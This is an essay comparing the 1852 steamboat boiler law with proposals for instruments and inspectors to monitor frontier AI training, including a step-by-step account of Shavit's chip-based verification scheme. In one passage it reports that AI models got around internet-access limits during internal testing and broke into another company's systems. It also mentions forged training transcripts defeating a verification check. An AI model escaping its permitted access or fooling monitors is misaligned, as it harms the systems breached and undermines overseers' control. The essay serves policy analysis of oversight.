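# The 1852 steamboat boiler law as a model for monitoring frontier AI training runs

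## How boilers burst and how AI models are trained

In August 1852 the United States Congress passed a law to prevent boiler explosions on passenger steamboats. It replaced a weaker 1838 law and called for gauges, pressure tests, licensed engineers and federal inspectors. Robert Fulton had launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion on an American boat came in June 1816, on the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 boats that blew up on western rivers over the next three decades, and 45 elsewhere.

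Regulators could use the same combination of required instruments and official inspection to oversee how companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Whether it suits AI training depends in large part on how boilers failed, what an engineer could see beforehand, and what a developer can see during training.

### The western-river boiler

A steamboat boiler is a closed iron vessel in which a fire turns water into steam to drive the engine. On the calmer rivers of the East, engines ran at only 4 to 8 pounds per square inch (psi). The Mississippi and the Ohio had swift currents and shallow beds, so boats there needed engines that were both powerful and light. Scientific American's *Low Pressure Engines on the Western Waters* attributes the failure of low-pressure engines on the Ohio to their weight, because the river ran very low in the dry season. Western builders instead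 raised the pressure to between 50 and 125 psi in the early engines and above 200 psi by the mid-1850s, according to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008).

The design of steamboat boilers had more or less settled by the end of the 1830s. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a large boat with up to seven boilers, each a cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, riveted from quarter-inch wrought iron. The fire burned at one end. Hot gas passed along the underside of the shell, came back through two wide tubes (the flues) that ran through the water inside, and went up the chimneys. Steam gathered in the space above the water.

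The flues had to stay under water. Water at 150 psi boils at about 366 degrees Fahrenheit, and as long as it covers the iron, it keeps the metal near that temperature no matter how hot the fire is. Bernhardt gives a margin of only about one inch of water over the flues of a western boiler, compared with six or seven inches in a low-pressure boiler and fourteen in a locomotive.

Too much pressure could burst even a boiler with plenty of water in it. In a cylinder, the pull on each square inch of the iron's cross-section equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the plate. At 150 psi, a boiler 42 inches in diameter made of quarter-inch iron is therefore under a pull of 12,600 pounds per square inch, before any allowance for rivet holes, rust or bad iron. In *The Practical Engineer*, a handbook published in Pittsburgh in 1853, Wallace thought a sound boiler of that size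 safe at 120 psi, but understood that boats were carrying 150, 175 and even 200.

Low water could wreck a boiler even at its ordinary pressure. Once the water fell below the tops of the flues, the exposed iron glowed red and softened, and the surrounding steam crushed the flue flat. The boiler then threw scalding water and steam over anyone nearby, and sometimes the whole vessel exploded. The blasts were so violent because water that is hot enough to boil but kept liquid by pressure turns to steam the moment the pressure drops. According to Bernhardt, a cubic foot of this water at 60 to 70 psi holds as much energy as a pound of gunpowder.

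River men disagreed about the last step, though hardly anyone doubted that low water was dangerous. Merrick, in *In the Engine-room*, a chapter of his pilot's memoir of the years 1854 to 1863, blamed cold water pumped onto red-hot plates for probably four-fifths of the Mississippi's explosions. He made this estimate without a count, and experiments at Philadelphia's Franklin Institute in the 1830s had already produced evidence against one version of the theory.

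### What the engineer had to go on

An engineer checked the water level with gauge cocks, small taps set one above another in the end of the boiler. Merrick describes three, set three inches apart, with the lowest just above the flues. The engineer pushed each one open with a broom handle and watched what came out. Water from the lower two and steam from the top one meant a healthy supply. If only the lowest gave water, it was time to pump. If even the lowest gave steam, the men on watch had to guess how far the water had dropped, but they pumped anyway.

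The taps could be misleading. Water in a hard-worked boiler foams, and foam at the tap looks like water. Charles Hinman, an engineer whom Bernhardt quotes on a set of boilers that burst in 1838, believed that the man on duty had mistaken foam for water. On some boats the lowest tap was also too low. Wallace recalled it being an inch and a half or two inches above the flues, and thought that in the short boilers of earlier years it should have been eight or ten.

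The safety valve limited the pressure. It was a plug over a hole in the boiler, held down by a weight on a lever. The valve opens when the steam pushes up harder than the lever pushes down. The opening pressure is the weight times its distance from the hinge, divided by the valve's distance from the hinge and by the area of the hole. A valve four inches across and three inches from the hinge, with a 100-pound weight 36 inches from the hinge, opens at about 95 psi, ignoring the weight of the lever. Hanging two ten-pound wrenches beside the weight raises the opening pressure to about 115 psi.

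Engineers did hang wrenches on the safety valve's lever. In Wallace's account, the engineer of a moving boat half-closed the throttle to keep pressure in reserve, the boiler made more steam than the engine used, and the valve began to blow. A wrench or two on the lever stopped the noise. Engineers had reason to want the extra steam, because a boat short of power in a strong current could end up on the rocks, and racing gave them another. Merrick noticed that when a rival was in sight, the second engineer tended to let the water run lower than the chief would, because a little water makes hot steam faster than a lot.

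Beyond that, crews relied on sound and habit. Merrick says that even a pilot, above the boilers, could tell something of their condition from the noise of the escape pipes. Reading such signs well depended on training, which was often minimal. Langlois and colleagues mention apprenticeships as short as three months. Thomas Haldeman, a captain and engineer who spent decades investigating explosions, complained in 1830 that scarcely one engineer in twenty could do the safety-valve calculation.

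The river had gauges before Congress required them. Thomas Borden began making steam gauges in 1847. According to a letter of May 1852, summarised by Bernhardt, people called them "humbug" and Borden had great trouble getting them onto boats. A newspaper piece from the same spring gave the price of a Borden gauge as $80. Haldeman was also recommending a magnetic water gauge. Glass water gauges, which let an engineer see the water level directly, became practical around 1850, when makers found a glass that steam did not cloud.

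It is less clear how many boats carried a steam gauge before the law. Bernhardt includes mercury pressure gauges in the engineers' standard equipment, but Borden's experience suggests that gauges were less common. So does a figure that Langlois and colleagues take from the historian Louis Hunter, of some 30 American patents for steam gauges between 1850 and 1860 and almost none before. Early gauges also had faults. Schäffer & Budenberg's *The Pressure Gauge*, a company history, says that mercury gauges stood up badly to the shaking of locomotives, and conditions in a steamboat's engine room were probably not much better. As late as December 1853, W. W. Guthrie, one of the new federal inspectors, wrote that gauges got out of order and that trusting them was an act of faith. He preferred to rely on the feel of the safety valve and the sight of water at the cocks. The distrust came partly from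 prejudice and partly from experience, and the surviving letters don't show how much came from each.

### Why boats exploded at the dock

Langlois and colleagues point out that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near landings. This was because the main shaft powered the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so the pumps stopped when the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning because raising steam again at every landing would have taken too long. Steam escaped through the safety valve, the water level fell, and nobody could add water until the wheels turned again.

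Engineers knew this and had two awkward remedies, though they often used neither. Wallace remembered boats steaming in a wide circle just to keep the pumps going while a rowing boat took passengers ashore. At wood-yards, where boats took on fuel, crews could disconnect the paddle wheels to run the engine without moving the boat.

The *Moselle* exploded on 25 April 1838, just after its engines started, as it was leaving Cincinnati. Wallace knew both engineers, and noted that the boat had short boilers, which boiled dry sooner than long ones, and no independent pump. Its captain had reportedly promised to beat another boat that had just pulled out ahead. The death toll is given as 81 in White's *Blood and Steam* (2019), about 150 by Wallace, and 151 by Langlois and colleagues. The *General Brown*, which also had no independent pump, burst a boiler on about the second turn of its wheels as it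 left a wood-yard, killing about forty people.

The solution was the "doctor", a pump with its own small steam engine, which let the crew keep feeding the boilers while the boat was stopped. Wallace first heard of one on a small steamer, the *Orleans*, and says that doctors came into general use about four years later. No federal rule had prompted their adoption, but by 1853 Wallace called them indispensable, especially on large boats.

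But a doctor did not control the pressure. The steamer *Fashion* had one when a flue collapsed as the boat passed through a lock. Wallace assumed there was enough water in the boilers and attributed the collapse to too much weight on the safety valve.

### What happens in a training run

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn one text into another. A training run is the process that sets the weights. For a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability so far, training takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

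During pretraining, the developer feeds the model most of its training data, an enormous body of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average penalty is called the training loss. After each batch of text, the software shifts all the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

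Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, a common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight per token. Pretraining such a model with a hundred billion weights on ten trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights. Developers do this mainly so that they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails. A checkpoint is also a working model, so anyone who has it can test it.

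A freshly pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Developers usually train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a program or solving a math problem, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be an answer key, a set of software tests, a person or another model. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

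Developers test a model throughout this process, and more heavily towards the end. Their capability evaluations measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems. Staff often begin using a model in their own work, writing code or helping with research, well before the public hears of it. At release, many companies keep the weights and sell access over the internet, while others publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The stages are less strictly ordered than this account suggests, because teams go back to earlier checkpoints, run stages in parallel, and build several products on one pretrained model.

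During a training run, the developer logs how many chips are working and how heavily they are used, the training loss, and the test scores of checkpoints. Engineers watch these figures closely because a run that stalls or goes wrong wastes a lot of money. Outsiders normally see none of this data live. They get the finished model and whatever report the company publishes, though some companies let government institutes or private testers examine a model shortly before release. Some open research projects have been exceptions. In 2022, for example, the international collaboration BigScience let the public follow the training of its model BLOOM.

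In 1852, Congress required steamboats to carry certain instruments and provided for officials to check them. People disagree about whether frontier AI training runs should be overseen in a similar way. One view is that governments should require developers to keep certain readings and should appoint inspectors with the right to examine them. Another is that nobody yet knows well enough what to measure, so publicly funded research has to come before any mandate. A third is that governments should leave training itself alone and rely on liability for harm, insurers, and rules about how people use the finished models.

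## What the 1852 steamboat law required

Congress first legislated against boiler explosions in July 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required owners to submit an inspector's certificate to get a steamboat licence. The 1852 law was largely a response to that act's failures.

### The law of 1838

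An owner or captain who needed an inspection applied to the federal district judge, who appointed one or more people "skilled and competent" to do it. The owner paid each inspector $5 for a yearly hull inspection and $5 for a boiler inspection every six months. The boiler certificate gave the age of the boilers and the inspector's opinion on whether they were sound. Congress did not define soundness, set a maximum pressure or require a test. Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection close to useless without a pressure test, and many inspections were not thorough.

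The law was supposed to work mainly by punishing people after an accident. Anyone working on a boat who caused a death through negligence was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour. In an injured passenger's suit for damages, a burst boiler or collapsed flue was prima facie evidence of negligence, so the owner had to show that nobody had been careless.

Congress gave crews one direct instruction about steam. They had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped or face a $200 penalty. Opening the valve kept the pressure down, but it also let water boil away while most boats' pumps were stopped.

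In December 1848 Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, reported to the Senate on how the steamboat law then in force was working, after a survey of customs collectors and others. Mashaw (2008) describes the complaints in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, a study of federal government in this period. The judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and engines, so a captain with bad boilers could look for an inspector who knew only hulls. A boat that ran through several districts could use the most lenient inspector on its route, and inspectors who competed for $5 fees had a reason to be lenient.

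The criminal penalties were no more effective, because juries would not convict engineers of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. Burke counted 18 federal prosecutions in ten years. Nine ended in convictions, and in six of those the government later remitted some or all of the penalty.

Burke's informants also said that the presumption of negligence had driven respectable owners out of the business. This claim is harder to believe, since Langlois and colleagues found that few people ever sued, partly because many owners had no assets worth collecting.

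Burke wanted the government to train and license engineers. Otherwise, he preferred stronger civil liability and insurers' requirements to more regulation. Congress accepted the licensing but not the rest of his advice. On 30 August 1852 it completed an act amending the 1838 law and expanding it from 13 sections to 44. Some sections covered lifeboats, fire pumps and dangerous cargo. Most of the boiler rules were in the very long ninth section.

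### Instruments and water

Before certifying a boat, inspectors had to be satisfied that its boilers had enough gauge cocks, a suitable water gauge and a suitable steam gauge. Congress did not specify a design or a standard of accuracy. Gauge cocks were already familiar, but steam gauges had met resistance on the river.

Inspectors also checked the size, number and condition of the safety valves. The statute let them take one valve "wholly from the control" of the crew if they thought it necessary, although Mashaw and Langlois and colleagues both describe a locked valve as a fixed requirement. Inspectors had to record on the boat's certificate the number of valves, the load on each, whether they had taken one out of the crew's control, and how they had secured it.

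The law also required fusible alloy, a metal mixed to melt at a known temperature. In a boiler with enough water, temperature rises with pressure, so each melting point corresponds to a pressure. Water boils at about 344 degrees Fahrenheit at 110 psi, for example, and at about 350 degrees at 120 psi. On the outermost boilers, the alloy had to melt at the temperature corresponding to the highest steam pressure allowed in service. On the inner boilers, it had to melt at the temperature for a pressure 10 psi higher. When the alloy melted, steam escaped through the opening it left. Because the alloy sat on the flues, it could also melt when low water left a flue bare and overheated, even at a modest pressure.

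Ten pounds of pressure changed the steam's temperature by only about six degrees, and alloy set to melt exactly at the working pressure could do so on a boat that was obeying the law. Congress may have recognized this problem, because for new boilers it accepted alloy that melted at ten pounds above the working pressure on the outer boilers and twenty pounds above it on the inner ones.

Inspectors had to confirm that each boat had "adequate and certain provision" for keeping the boiler water at least four inches above the flues, whether or not the boat was moving. Western boats had usually kept it about one inch above. In practice, the rule required a pump that ran independently of the main engines, such as a doctor, which many boats already had.

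Letting the water fall below three inches was an offence unless an inevitable accident caused it. This legal minimum was near the middle tap of those Merrick described. The engineer responsible faced a $100 fine, and so did the captain if he had ordered or allowed it. If an explosion or a collapsed flue followed, either could also go to prison for six to eighteen months.

### The yearly test

Inspectors had to test every boiler before its first use and once a year after that. In this hydrostatic test, they filled the boiler with water and pumped in more until the pressure was well above the normal operating level. Cold water under pressure stores very little energy and does not flash into steam, so a weak boiler leaks or splits without exploding.

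Congress based the test on a standard boiler. This was a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches in diameter, made "in the best manner" from inspected iron plates at least a quarter of an inch thick. Its highest working pressure was 110 psi and its test pressure was 165 psi, one and a half times as much. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with the standard boiler's.

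The pull on the iron equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the plate. The standard boiler has a radius of 21 inches and plate 0.25 inches thick, so the pull in service is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. Under test it is 165 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 13,860.

In *An Experimental Inquiry into the Strength of Wrought-Iron Plates* (1850), Fairbairn described pulling English boiler plates apart with a weighted lever to measure their strength. They broke at an average of about 52,500 pounds per square inch, but the weakest broke at about 43,800 and the strongest at about 61,600.

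But the seams limit a boiler's strength. Fairbairn found that a riveted joint was weaker than the plate, though many people assumed it was stronger because the iron there is double. Punching the holes removes metal, and a joint with a single row of rivets bends under load. The tests suggested that a single-riveted joint had 46 per cent of the strength of a solid plate. Fairbairn raised this to 56 per cent for practical use, to allow for the longer rows of rivets in a real boiler and the grip between the plates. The figure for a double row was 70 per cent.

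At 56 per cent of the plate's strength, a single-riveted seam in average plate would break at about 29,400 pounds per square inch. The table compares this with the pull at the law's two pressures and at two of the pressures Wallace understood boats to be carrying.

| Pressure in the standard boiler | Pull on the iron (pounds per square inch) | Share of a single-riveted seam's strength |
|---|---|---|
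| 110 psi, the legal working limit | 9,240 | 31% |
| 150 psi, on some western boats | 12,600 | 43% |
| 165 psi, the yearly test | 13,860 | 47% |
| 200 psi, the highest Wallace mentions | 16,800 | 57% |

By this estimate, a new standard boiler would burst at about 350 psi, a little over three times its working limit. The estimate is rough because Fairbairn tested new English plates and Congress did not specify how many rows of rivets an American boiler needed.

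Some engineers wanted a larger margin. *Modern Steam Practice*, a later manual, repeats Professor Rankine's rule that the bursting pressure ought to be six times the working pressure. The standard boiler comes close to this based on the strength of solid plate, but falls well short based on that of a single-riveted seam. *Regulation of Steam-Vessels*, an 1870s codification of the steamboat laws, limited the strain in a single-riveted boiler to one-sixth of the strength of its plates. For plate that breaks at 55,440 pounds per square inch, the limit is exactly 9,240, so the 110-pound standard was about right for good iron under the later rule. The standard was also close to Wallace's figure of 120 psi.

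A boiler that passed the test could, on that day, withstand one and a half times the pressure it was allowed to carry. Rust, scale and overheating could reduce that margin within the year. The test could not show that a boiler was as good as new, because a standard boiler would fail at 165 psi only if it had lost more than about half its strength.

The standard also gave the steam gauge a new use. An engineer learns little from a reading of 130 psi without knowing what the boiler can stand. Once inspectors had tested the boiler and set its limit at 110 psi, anyone who could read the gauge could see that the pressure was 20 psi too high. The same limit determined how much weight the safety valve could carry and when the fusible alloy should melt, and deliberately exceeding it was a crime. All of this depended on the gauge being accurate.

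### Other boilers and the quality of the iron

The limit was lower for wider boilers. The stress in a boiler 48 inches across, with the same quarter-inch plate, reaches 9,240 pounds per square inch at a pressure of about 96 psi, so its test pressure would be about 144 psi.

The rule is less clear for narrow boilers. By strength alone, a 36-inch boiler could carry 128 psi. But Congress also capped the test pressure for high-pressure boilers at 165 psi. If the test must be one and a half times the working pressure, no such boiler could be rated above 110 psi. Langlois and colleagues treat 110 psi as an absolute ceiling, but the statute's instruction to rate boilers "whether of greater or less diameter" by their strength suggests a sliding scale. According to Mashaw, the supervising inspectors, the nine officers who headed the new system, had to adopt more specific rules on diameter and pressure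 in August 1853.

An owner could ask for a lower test pressure if he accepted a lower working pressure. Low-pressure boilers, which were common in the East, could work at up to three-quarters of their test pressure. For boilers already in service when the law passed, inspectors could depart from the rules where applying them would be unjust, if they thought it safe. They had to give the reason in the certificate and could never allow a working pressure above the test pressure.

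All these calculations assumed decent iron, and a buyer could not judge a plate by looking at it. Manufacturers therefore had to stamp each plate with their name, the place of manufacture, the quality of the iron, and whether they had hammered it. Where practicable, the stamp had to stay visible once the plate was in a boiler. The iron had to equal good iron made with charcoal.

Inspectors were supposed to check the iron's quality themselves, not just read the stamp. Anyone who built or used a steamboat boiler made of unstamped iron forfeited $500. Counterfeiting a stamp could bring a fine and two years in prison. A person who used another maker's mark to deceive was also liable to anyone hurt as a result.

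The Secretary of the Treasury had to prescribe the form of the stamp. Mashaw found that manufacturers did not get their stamping instructions until 10 February 1853, almost six weeks after the boiler rules took effect on the western rivers.

### Licensed crews and appointed inspectors

The 1852 law licensed engineers and pilots but not inspectors, who were public officers appointed by the government. Inspectors had different duties from engineers and pilots and were held accountable in a different way.

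Engineers applied for a certificate from the local inspectors, who examined each applicant and any proof of experience. The inspectors had to be satisfied about the applicant's "character, habits of life, knowledge, and experience". There was no set course of study or standard examination, although Burke had recommended both. Successful applicants swore an oath to do their duties faithfully and received a one-year certificate for a particular class of engineer. The first certificate cost $5 and each renewal $1.

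The law fined engineers and pilots $100 for working without a licence, and fined anyone who employed them the same amount. If a boat lost an engineer during a voyage through no fault of its owner or captain, it could use an unlicensed substitute until another licensed engineer was found.

Licensing also gave inspectors a source of information. Engineers and pilots had to help them examine the boat, point out every defect in its hull or steam machinery, and report serious accidents as soon as they could. Those who failed to do this lost their licences, so an engineer who kept quiet to please an owner risked more than his job with that owner.

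The 1852 law did not require licences for captains, who often gave the orders to hurry. The codification of the 1870s extended licensing to captains and chief mates.

The President, with the advice of the Senate, appointed the nine supervising inspectors for their knowledge of steam navigation and paid them $1,500 a year plus travel. In each of 25 customs districts, the supervising inspector, the district judge and the chief customs officer chose two local inspectors, subject to approval by the Secretary of the Treasury. One examined hulls and the other examined boilers, a division that addressed the complaint that hardly anyone understood both. The two inspectors also formed the local board that licensed crews.

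Local inspectors received fixed salaries, from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspection, depending on the boat's size, but the money went to the Treasury. An inspector therefore had no legal way to earn more by approving a bad boiler. An inspector who took any other payment lost the job and could face six months in prison. No inspector could examine a boat in which he or a business associate had an interest.

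Mashaw points out that the inspectors had to come from the steamboat business, because nobody else would have known enough. John Shallcross, the first president of the supervising inspectors' board, had been a steamboat captain and had inspected hulls for insurance underwriters. Many of the posts were probably part-time.

### Visits, hearings and penalties

A passenger steamer needed a certificate from the inspectors to get its papers from the customs office. Running without those papers carried the $500 penalty from the 1838 law. The inspectors had to swear that what they had written was true, and a copy of the certificate hung where passengers were likely to see it. The captain had to keep two copies of the law on board and show one to any passenger who asked.

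Besides the yearly inspection, local inspectors had to examine boats as they came and went, often enough to catch neglect and new defects. Congress did not require them to give notice. One inspector could do this alone, and if he found a problem, he told the captain in writing what to repair. The captain could appeal to the full local board and then to the supervising inspector. If he ignored the order and kept running, he and the owner became liable for any injury to passengers from the defects listed in the notice.

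Boards also held hearings on the conduct of engineers and pilots. They could compel witnesses to attend and could question them under oath. If they found incompetence, or negligence that had endangered life, they had to suspend or revoke the licence at once. An engineer or pilot who lost a licence had thirty days to ask the supervising inspector for a fresh hearing. The local board had to supply its reasons in writing, and Mashaw found no earlier federal law that required written reasons for an administrative decision.

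In March 1853 the *Baltimore Sun* reported what it believed to be the first disciplinary case. The Cincinnati board had investigated a collision in fog between the *Fall City* and the *Pittsburgh*. It briefly suspended the pilots because they had not sounded their bells and whistles at least every two minutes, as the new rules required.

Congress also tried to stop owners from shopping for a lenient inspector. After one board refused a boat a certificate, no other board could inspect it, and neither could the first, until the owner had dealt with the objections. Inspectors in one district could not cancel repairs that another district had ordered unless the boat's condition had changed. They also could not license a person from elsewhere whom another board had rejected as unfit. Customs officers circulated the names of rejected applicants and of boats whose owners had refused to make repairs.

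The law made tampering a crime even if no one was hurt. The offence covered intentionally weighting or blocking a safety valve, such as by hanging a wrench on its lever, using any device to raise the pressure above the certified limit, and interfering with an instrument that showed the state of the water or steam. Each person involved forfeited $200 and could also be imprisoned for up to eighteen months, even if they had acted under orders. Prosecution still depended on someone discovering the tampering.

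The law also punished inspectors who knowingly signed false certificates, with a fine of up to $500, six months in prison, or both. Supervising inspectors oversaw the local boards and could go aboard any licensed vessel. If they suspected a board had failed in its duty, they reported it to the Secretary of the Treasury, who could remove the inspectors responsible.

Injured passengers could still sue. The captain, the owner and the vessel itself were liable for the full damage if it came from a breach of the law or from a known defect in the hull or steam machinery. It is unclear whether the old presumption of negligence survived. Langlois and colleagues write that Congress removed it at the owners' urging, but the statute does not expressly repeal either the presumption or the manslaughter clause. It has only a general clause repealing earlier provisions inconsistent with it.

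### Provisions for learning more

Congress passed these rules while engineers were still arguing about why boilers exploded and which gauges to trust, so it made the supervising inspectors collect evidence as well as enforce the law. They had to take statements from people with practical experience of building and running steamboats. The subjects included the causes of explosions and collapsed flues, the merits of different boilers, and the advantages and disadvantages of the safety valves, water gauges and steam gauges in use. The Secretary of the Treasury had to publish a set of questions, pass the answers to Congress, and recommend any further legislation.

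The supervising inspectors also had to meet at least once a year to make rules for themselves and the local boards. According to Mashaw, they first met in Washington on 27 October 1852 and within a week adopted standard forms and initial rules for inspections and pilots.

Congress told the Secretary of the Treasury to supply boiler-testing instruments "of uniform construction", so that a test in Pittsburgh would give the same result as one in New Orleans. The supervising inspectors chose the type of pump, and the Navy arranged to make it at its Washington yard.

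### Boats outside the law

The new system covered steamers that carried passengers, and not even all of those. Congress exempted:

- ferries
- tugs and towboats
- public vessels of the United States
- vessels of other countries
- steamers of up to 150 tons that worked wholly or partly on canals.

The 1852 law also exempted ferries and boats that carried only freight, although freight boats' boilers could explode just as violently and ferries carried many people. Mashaw notes that these boats stayed under the 1838 law, with its $5 inspections. Within a year the supervising inspectors were asking Congress to extend the new system to them, and the codification of the 1870s required inspections and licensed crews on ferries, tugs and freight boats.

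Licensing and the appointment of inspectors began as soon as the law passed. The other requirements took effect on 1 January 1853 in the western river districts, Mobile and Galveston, and on 1 March everywhere else. Steamboat owners petitioned for more time, and on 7 January 1853 Congress allowed inspectors to give a boat another ninety days to comply if its shortcomings were not the fault of the owner or captain.

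## The case for mandatory instruments and inspectors in AI training

Keith Lindsey's law review note *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (July 2026) draws three lessons for AI from the steamboat laws. Rules need technical detail, which the 1838 law lacked. A central body should enforce them, as the federal Steamboat Inspection Service did from 1871. The rules should cover how people use a technology as well as how they build it. Lindsey's example is the power under the 1871 law to limit the number of passengers on a boat.

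Lindsey applies these lessons to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess the risks of these models and be able to shut them down completely. A new Board of Frontier Models would have helped settle the details.

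Lindsey thinks the bill repeated the mistake of 1838 by leaving too much for officials to fill in later. Developers would have judged their own risks, and no official would have had to find a model safe before its release. The $100 million cost threshold was another weakness, because the state could not lower it and large models would have fallen below it as training got cheaper. In his veto message, Newsom raised a different problem, that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

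### Lindsey's history and the 1852 statute

Under the 1852 statute, nine supervising inspectors made common rules for the local boards, which does not fit Lindsey's description of a decentralised system with no central regulatory body. The local boards still did most of the work, so the difference from the 1871 system was one of degree. A lack of central oversight is therefore not enough to explain later disasters such as the *Sultana* explosion in 1865.

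The 1852 law punished engineers who let the boiler water get too low, and pilots had to follow rules on signalling in fog. Lindsey therefore overstates the freedom of licensed crews in writing that they could run their boats more or less as they liked, provided they respected the pressure limit and left the safety equipment alone. Correcting this strengthens Lindsey's third lesson, since Congress was already regulating use in 1852.

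Lindsey makes a smaller error in describing the "explosion" of the *Henry Clay*, a Hudson River steamer that burned a month before the law passed. The fire was a good argument for lifeboats and fire pumps but had little to do with boiler gauges.

The complaint about delegation is also weaker than it looks. In 1852 Congress left many decisions to officials, including what counted as a suitable steam gauge, but it set the most important numbers itself, such as the standard boiler's working pressure and the depth of water over the flues. The numbers in SB 1047 only determined which developers had duties. The bill set no numerical limit on how dangerous a model could be, and probably no one in 2024 could have supplied one.

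Lindsey warns against regulating out of fear and does not argue for the strictest possible rules. One of the "red flags" of the title is a British law of 1865 that made a person with a flag walk ahead of every steam-powered road vehicle. Lindsey's model for inspection is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors have offices at the power plants but report to administrators elsewhere.

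### Why oversight would start before release

The general case for overseeing AI development is older than Lindsey's note. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that experts develop safety standards, that developers report to regulators, and that the government enforce the standards through a supervisory authority or licences. Its 24 authors came from universities and policy institutes, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

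Advocates of mandatory monitoring gave several reasons to begin during training rather than wait until a company releases a model. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training. Someone can steal the weights before release, and rules on the developer's product can't recover them. Companies also use new models internally and may never release some of them.

The risk from internal use is no longer hypothetical. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rules that applied only to released products would have taken effect too late to prevent this.

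Anderljung and colleagues suggested testing checkpoints partway through training. A licence to develop frontier models could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run. They pointed out that the United States already regulates some research this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

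However, they did not think the models of 2023 justified licensing. They wanted governments to begin with standards and reporting and build expertise, because rules made too early could entrench bad practices. So even these supporters of licensing would not have copied the whole 1852 system at once.

Competition is another argument for requiring instruments and inspectors. Shavit (2023) argues in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that companies could spend more on safety if they knew that rivals were not secretly skipping it. Steamboat captains had a similar problem, because one who kept boiler pressure down could lose passengers to one who did not.

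### Shavit's scheme, step by step

Shavit set out to show how an inspector could check a rule about large training runs without seeing the developer's secrets. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme has six steps:

1. Governments keep a directory of specialised AI chips and their owners, starting at the factory.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the portion of the model's weights in the chip's memory. It also computes a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint of those weights, and stores it where the chip's owner cannot change it.
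3. The developer keeps a "training transcript", which consists of the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching transcript. On a separate set of computers that both sides trust, software repeats a few short stretches of the training, each from one checkpoint to the next. The results should be very close to the developer's checkpoints, though small hardware differences mean they will not be identical.
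6. If the transcript holds up, inspectors can check it against the rules. These might limit the training compute, the kinds of data, the amount of reinforcement learning, or the finished model's scores on particular tests.

The fifth step most resembles the steamboat inspector's pressure test, because the inspector does not have to trust the owner's readings.

Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of the chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month (1 − e⁻³). A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8 per cent chance of holding evidence of the run (0.04 × 0.95). The chance that *n* inspections all miss is 0.962ⁿ, which falls below 10 per cent when *n* reaches 60. Shavit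 also gives 60 inspections a year for this case.

Smaller runs are much harder to catch. A run the size of the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would need only about ten of the 100,000 chips for a year. Inspectors would have to examine about 24,000 chips a year to have the same chance of finding it.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to monitor training runs of about 10²⁵ operations worldwide. With ten million chips in use, inspectors would make about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 of them, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a more recent count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If Shavit's other assumptions hold, the higher count would roughly double the number of inspectors needed, though a higher compute threshold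 would reduce it.

The scheme was an incomplete design. The largest gap was in step five, because researchers had already found ways to forge transcripts that passed an earlier version of the check. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Shavit also had no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt for the time being.

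### What later proposals would record and check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, extend this approach to agreements between rival states. Organisations would declare which large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. The declarations would include model weights, training code, and data from both training and use, under technical protections against leaks. Inspectors would then have four things to establish:

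- whether the declarations are accurate
- whether the declared activities follow the rules
- whether known clusters are doing anything undeclared
- whether anyone has hidden clusters.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI training. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect these three to be ready first, because many of the technical methods do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

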